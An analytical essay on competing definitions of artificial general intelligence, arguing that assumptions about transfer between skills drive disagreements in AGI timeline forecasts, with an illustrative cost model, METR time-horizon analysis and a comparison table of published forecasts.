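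Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of algorithms, each designed for one type of question. This assumption is safe for people but not for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system with new material. This guards against memorised answers, but not against a system built from separate specialists, each trained on one kind of task. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation.

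### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". They define this as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human abilities. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They argue that checking skills one by one is futile because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited.

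In practice, such a system needs transfer, because without relevant knowledge it would have to learn everything from examples of the new task, which is slow. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that the system could get generic knowledge from unlabelled data and plan for tasks it has never practised by using a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop.

However, they do not want one network to hold every finished skill. They expect a network that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to be worse at each than a specialist, because the tasks compete for its capacity. Their main example of a specialist is the protein-prediction system AlphaFold. Evidence from games is more mixed. Gato fell well short of a specialist on Atari, but the first SIMA agent beat specialists in all seven environments where researchers compared them.

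Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, which comes close to describing the drive. They should accept its structure, but it would still fail their definition because it cannot adapt. Adding a program that trains new specialists would fix this, and the program's speed would then matter a great deal. If two companies own identical drives and a new task appears, one might train a network from scratch in six months while the other starts from a network with broad knowledge and finishes in a day. Under OpenAI's definition, the drives would have rated equally the day before, though only one company could respond quickly.

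The proposal does not specify what to count when measuring speed. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people but cost far more to run, so the choice of unit can change which of them ranks higher. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave others to decide which tasks are useful.

### General without being universal

LeCun and his co-authors reject the word "general" partly because they think human intelligence is specialised. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Legg and Hutter had used chess to make nearly the opposite point. They argued that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Only the Kasparov example has much to do with transfer, because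 it concerns how well a person copes with change rather than the highest level a person can reach.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the argument, a brain with enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything computable, which makes it "extremely general" even if no actual person can master everything.

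Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of any machine. For example, almost all rules that turn 100 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer have no pattern, so learning one would mean storing an answer for each of about 10^30 combinations of inputs, which no physical system could do. The argument therefore shows that no system is universal, which leaves open whether people are more general than a chess program.

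They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the standard versions give all environments equal weight, while their own formula gives simple ones more. This answers the theorem, but a system with finite resources still can't be good at everything. Hassabis's distinction allows for this, because a system can be general across the problems people are likely to meet without being able to solve every problem.

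### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines have now reached general intelligence. They assume that people have it. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of notes on the article, quotes them setting aside the view that nobody does, which they call coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. They hold that a fair standard cannot demand perfection or abilities beyond those of people.

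They also hold that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use to judge one another. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. They argue that leading language models already meet the lower two, and they accuse sceptics of "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

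*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their reply in *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including transfer to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. Capraro writes, in a summary reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), that Chen and colleagues confuse benchmark performance with the ability to handle novelty. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. The reply cites medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes to the data.

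Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly outside the task. In a more recent comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but used different criteria and remained confident when the evidence was poor.

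Their claim about the original meaning of AGI is doubtful. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. His description is at least as close to OpenAI's economic definition as to one based on transfer. The economic evidence, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is also weak because productivity gains depend on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

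Their objection to benchmarks is much stronger, and the studies of reworded test items and practice on test formats support it. Both sides seem to value flexibility. The opening of Chen and colleagues' article, which Conffab reprints, presents the Turing test as a test of "flexible, general cognitive competence". The two sides disagree about whether success at many difficult tasks is good evidence of such competence.

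The inference usually holds for people, because nobody has time to train separately for every possible exam. The drive shows why it can fail for a machine. The drive could include specialists for each olympiad and each kind of doctoral problem, pass the middle tier and still fail a task that nobody had listed. Chen and colleagues could reply that conversation ranges too widely for prepared specialists, so a model that copes with it must be generalising. That is reasonable, but near transfer from a vast amount of text may be enough for most conversations.

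Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", as if the two were the same. Another part is about how much behaviour can prove. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the role they play. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a later letter to *Nature*, sets a much stricter standard, under which a system counts as AGI only if its known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. No computer program could meet that standard, since everything a program does follows from its mechanism.

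Researchers can test a system's flexibility by giving it held-out tasks and checking what it was trained on, without first settling what understanding is. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games in September is the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted in February, despite the doubt about its practice on similar games.

### Uneven abilities

Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality and level of ability separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI had arrived because the models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. In effect, they treated transfer from predicting text as the mark of generality. Morris and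 colleagues replied that a system must also perform its many tasks reliably. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, raised efficiency again when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

Others doubt that AGI will arrive at a definite moment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). In February 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless" if systems remain excellent at many complex tasks and bad at many simple ones, according to Das in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*.

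Bengio had co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition four months earlier, and the scores based on it illustrate his point. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Strong transfer between all skills would tend to reduce such gaps, because progress in one area would improve the others. With weak transfer, a system could be far better than any person in some areas for years before its weakest ability reached human level. Some of those advanced abilities could be dangerous, so Bengio wants scientists to evaluate capabilities and risks carefully without waiting for an AGI moment.

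## What transfer results imply for timeline forecasts

If learning one skill helps only a little with learning others, a system's worst abilities could trail its best by many years, and a forecast of AGI is a forecast of when the system will acquire the last skill it needs. If transfer is strong, the last skills should take little extra effort to learn. Forecasters seldom state which they assume. Some sceptics do, and use their assumption to argue against early AGI.

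### The sceptics' argument

A version of the argument that circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires positive transfer, so that learning one skill makes others easier to learn.
2. Networks trained on many unlike tasks show little transfer, or get worse.
3. Larger networks of the same kind, with more training, will have the same problem.

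Scaling up current methods will therefore not produce AGI soon. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, makes a closely related argument from how slowly AI systems learn, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%.

People who are not sceptics also think general intelligence requires transfer. In *Demis Hassabis*, a recorded conversation, the head of Google DeepMind calls transfer to a totally new domain the key to general intelligence. His example is that he would bring experience from many other board games to a new one. But a new board game is closer to what he already knows than a totally new domain would be. Whether AGI needs even this much transfer depends on how AGI is defined, since a collection of specialist models could meet OpenAI's definition.

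Bouchard illustrates slow learning with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating recorded human games, it played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. But AlphaStar had trained only on StarCraft, whereas the professional already knew about maps, armies and opponents. The comparison shows how much practice it takes to learn without transfer, but it doesn't show that networks are incapable of transfer.

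Whether transfer is positive or negative seems to depend on the tasks, the order of training and the design of the network. Gato's results on Atari fit the claim that mixed training brings little or negative transfer, but other results show that this isn't a general rule. The first SIMA agent beat specialist agents, training on text improved vision even when the text replaced images, and training on mathematics improved performance on some tests of programming and planning. In other cases transfer failed. Janus-Pro, for example, could read Welsh but couldn't generate images from Welsh prompts.

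The claim about scaling is harder to test. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another scale-up of reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already made would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This assumes that training methods do not become more efficient, and a commenter replied that much recent progress had come from better algorithms. Bouchard also argued that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. This was weak support for a long forecast, and an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, weighs that result as one of seven pieces of evidence.

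In the comments, Bouchard dismissed nearly all benchmarks as evidence of progress towards AGI, "with perhaps the sole exception of the ARC-AGI benchmarks". Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise, but by Bouchard's standard the rise ought to be at least some evidence of progress towards AGI.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several researchers who have left leading companies to try other designs, but notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Results on transfer are mixed. Larger versions of Gemma 3 were no more efficient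 than smaller ones at transferring names between text and portraits, but robots with more varied training learned more from human video.

Even a reader who finds the argument persuasive should hesitate to accept Bouchard's figure of 0.1%. If each of the three premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If AGI by 2032 has only a 5% chance when at least one premise is false, the overall chance is at least 1.4%, more than ten times Bouchard's figure. A forecast below 0.1% requires near certainty about every premise, or a separate reason to expect a long wait.

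### Patel's argument from what laboratories build

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models are about to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't soon learn this way.

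Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point. He argues that employers value people because nobody has to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He thinks every job contains many such tasks, which change from day to day.

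One reply is that even an excellent learner should not have to learn common skills repeatedly. If a model needed 20 hours to master a spreadsheet program, a million copies learning it separately would take 20 million hours to learn something the developer could have taught once. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. His concession weakens the argument considerably, because a developer would build an Excel environment whether or not its models were good learners. Such environments are therefore poor evidence of how well models learn. Heavy spending on teaching skills that only a handful of customers need would be much better evidence that models learn poorly.

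Another reply is that coverage may be enough. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that most of the remaining progress to AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, requires only ordinary research and engineering. Events since Patel wrote also give this reply some support. Wiblin recalls that programmers began to trust AI agents with substantial projects in December 2025, although he could see no progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment. The best explanation he has found is that more data, computing and reinforcement learning made each step reliable enough for a long chain of steps to succeed.

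Revenue has also grown faster than Patel expected. He predicted that by 2030 models would have made significant progress on continual learning and would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026. Annualized revenue is a single month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what the companies have actually earned. Patel could also answer that this revenue is still small compared with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers collectively earn.

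The choice Patel offers also leaves out a middle case, in which a model with fixed weights learns within a session by keeping notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. That might be enough for working with a laboratory's slides if a colleague explained the method and the notes were kept until the next day, but probably not for a skill that takes a person months of practice.

Driving shows that training a model for one occupation can take a long time. A writer for the publication Transformer passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while the model behind Waymo's driverless taxis has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo sells a working service, so slow learning has not prevented automation. But a company that had to repeat this effort for every occupation would need an enormous amount of time or money.

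### An illustrative model of the cost of skills

How much time or money depends on whether each skill makes the next one cheaper. The model below is invented to show this, and its numbers are not estimates of real costs. Suppose that a developer must teach a system 1,000 skills, and that the cost of each depends on how many came before:

cost of the k-th skill = k^(−a)

Suppose the kth skill a network learns takes k^(−a) units of training, so the first skill always takes 1 unit. The exponent a measures transfer. At a = 0, earlier skills don't help, and every skill takes the same amount of training. The hundredth skill takes a tenth as much training as the first at a = 0.5, and a hundredth as much at a = 1. If a is negative, skills interfere with each other, and each new one takes more training than the last.

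| Transfer (a) | Cost of the 1,000th skill | Total for 1,000 skills | Time at 100 units a year | Cost of 1,000 more skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31.6 | about 21,100 | 211 years | about 38,600 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 years | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | about 236 | 2.4 years | about 162 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | about 62 | 7 months | about 26 |
| 1 | 0.001 | about 7.5 | 4 weeks | about 0.7 |

Two forecasters who agree about budgets, computing and the list of skills could therefore disagree by almost a decade if one assumes a = 0 and the other a = 0.5. The last column matters if new kinds of work keep appearing. Without transfer, a second thousand skills costs as much as the first thousand, while at a = 1 the whole second thousand costs less than the first skill alone.

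Growing budgets reduce the disagreement. If the developer spends 100 units in the first year and doubles its spending every year, it can pay for all 1,000 skills in about three and a half years, even with no transfer. This is the strongest form of the case for coverage, but it fails if spending levels off before all the skills are covered.

The results on languages from Longpre and colleagues allow a rough estimate of *a* for one group of related tasks. Training on four times as many languages required 2.74 times as much data in total. In this model the total grows roughly as the number of skills to the power 1 − *a*, so *a* is about 0.27. But the larger set of languages also needed a neural network 1.4 times as large. The computing required is roughly proportional to data multiplied by network size, so it rose about 3.8 times, and *a* for computing is only about 0.03. Transfer therefore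 saved a good deal of data but almost no computing. Languages also have more in common than most pairs of occupations do.

The model leaves out a great deal, including that skills differ in difficulty, that transfer depends on which skills came first, and that some skills have hardly any training data. Bouchard gives the example of psychotherapy, where almost all sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons. The objection about missing data is serious if *a* is near zero, because the developer then needs a full set of recordings that does not exist. It is much weaker if a system needs only a few sessions because of what it learned elsewhere.

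If the data a model needs to learn its nth skill is proportional to n^(−a), a developer could measure a directly by teaching skills in random order and recording how much data each one needed to reach a fixed standard. The hundredth skill would need 56% as much data as the tenth if a were 0.25, and 32% as much if it were 0.5. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a broad range of work, so forecasters have to guess a, and their forecasts depend heavily on that guess.

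### Time horizons in software and elsewhere

Many forecasters start from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to METR (2026), the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months.

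The tasks come from a narrow part of the economy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a program can check. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the current set has too few tasks that long. Leading models reached this limit in the spring of 2026.

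If METR's trend continued, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months at the faster rate, or about four years at the slower one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend this way and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast. Its margins of error reflect the choice of models but not of tasks. Anyone who reads such a date as the arrival of AGI is assuming either that software skill transfers to other work or that developers will train models on that work just as successfully.

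METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested part of this assumption with nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving software. Its curve relates success to task length:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks β is about 0.6, so a model has a 35% chance on a task twice as long as its horizon and an 80% chance on one about a fifth as long. Multiple-choice tests need a further correction for guessing. Where a benchmark's publishers gave only an overall score, METR had to assume the same value of β, which it warns can cause large errors.

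| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, since longer videos were barely harder | Not estimated |

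If the time horizon for computer use is 100 times shorter than for software tasks, it is 6.6 doublings behind. Doubling every four months, it would reach the level software tasks had at the start in a little over two years, close to METR's own estimate of the lag. At the pace of Tesla's self-driving software, it would take 11 years. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the date at which AI could automate a whole economy depends mostly on how fast the slowest domains improve. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons in the comparison, and the benchmarks barely covered management or nursing, the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

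Similar growth in several domains does not prove transfer between them, because developers were training models in several of those domains at once. METR also points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Much ordinary work is harder to improve on this way because it takes more resources to run and score.

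No newer comparison of the same kind has replaced the 2025 one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still relies on it for the claim that computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter, although models have improved greatly since.

### A broader test with ordinary work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest later study across occupations, uses a different method. It tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

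On tasks with a substantial text component, models' average success rate ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Within most fields, success fell only slowly, or not measurably, as tasks got longer. Models were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which models improve gradually at most tasks at once. They contrast it with "crashing waves", in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding.

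Comparing their reported doubling time of 2.7 months with METR's four is misleading because their curve is so flat. In METR's formula, their slope corresponds to a β of about 0.08, far below the 0.25 at which METR stops treating a time horizon as meaningful. Doubling a task's length lowers a model's success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so each doubling of the horizon represents only about 2 points of improvement. That adds up to roughly 9 points a year. By the same arithmetic, the 19-point gap between legal and maintenance work would be a thousandfold difference in time horizon. The choice of unit can make the same data look like steady progress across fields or like vast differences between them.

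Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent progress continues, models will complete most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, which they regard as an upper bound. The choice of tasks also favours the models, because GPT-4 selected them as ones where a language model could save time. Since the tasks were self-contained, the study did not test whether a model could learn the habits of a particular workplace, the ability Patel thinks is missing.

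The study is good evidence that progress has not been confined to software, but weak evidence about what caused it. Strong transfer would explain broad improvement across thousands of tasks, because developers can hardly have trained on every task separately. But nobody outside the companies knows what they trained on, and much of the work consists of writing and summarising, which are similar tasks.

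### An automated coder first

Software may matter more than its share of the economy suggests, because AI research is largely done on computers. AI Futures, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts its forecasts with an automated coder, a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Automated coding would speed up research, which might produce systems that choose experiments well and eventually systems that learn as efficiently as people. In this sequence, early systems only need to help discover the methods that would make transfer from coding to other jobs possible, so they do not need much of that transfer themselves. Forethought made the same argument in response to worries about data bottlenecks.

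The sequence still depends on a smaller amount of transfer, from coding to the rest of research. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Wiblin cautions that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up less of employees' time as models automate it. Other parts, such as deciding which questions are worth a month of computing, could lag by many years. He also reports METR's rule of thumb that a model that succeeds at half the tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, never completes another third and is inconsistent on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the inconsistent third, so people still have to do the tasks the model never completes.

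Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the method that gives people that ability. Bouchard similarly objects that an AI would need the breakthroughs it was supposed to find before it could do research. Both treat research as a single ability that a system either has or lacks. People designed aircraft without being able to fly, and a system could similarly improve a learning method it does not use. Learning efficiency is also fairly easy to score, since a program can train a network on a small set of examples and test it on held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning has worked well on this kind of problem. However, methods that work in small networks often disappoint in large ones, and large experiments are slow and expensive.

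A laboratory close to automating research would still have a reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides, contrary to Patel's further claim, because customers pay for slides and that revenue funds research.

### The current spread of forecasts

The forecasts in the table below range from 2028 to 2116, and much of that range comes from differences in what is being forecast. Khoja, a co-author of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, gives dates for a score of at least 95 out of 100 on their test of ten abilities. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, has one question on "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests. Another, on the "first general AI system", adds a long adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a model car.

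The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). Its 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The oldest forecasts in the table come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The survey is useful mainly for showing how much the wording of a question matters.

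| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What must happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoja and Hiscott (Khoja's forecast) | October 2025 | At least 95 out of 100 on the ten abilities | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely | Within "the next decade or two" |
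| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | Learns quickly and efficiently | Under 0.1% by end of 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Able to do every task | 50% by 2047 |
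| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Able to do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The researchers in the 2023 survey put full automation of occupations 69 years after full automation of tasks, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. Answers this sensitive to wording should not carry much weight. The institute's panel answered a better-specified question, but the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast. Doubts about transfer affect his forecast the least, because a system can score well on most of the ten abilities by training on each one.

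The panel's definition depends on transfer much more, because it isn't met until a system can do the last occupation. In the model of 1,000 skills, a developer without transfer has spent half the total cost after teaching half the skills. At a = 1 it has spent about 91%, which leaves about 9% for the remaining 500 skills. With weak transfer, a system could therefore do most occupations many years before it could do all of them, and the short and long forecasts in the table could both be right about the events they describe. With strong transfer, the two events would be close together, and at least one group of forecasters would be badly wrong.
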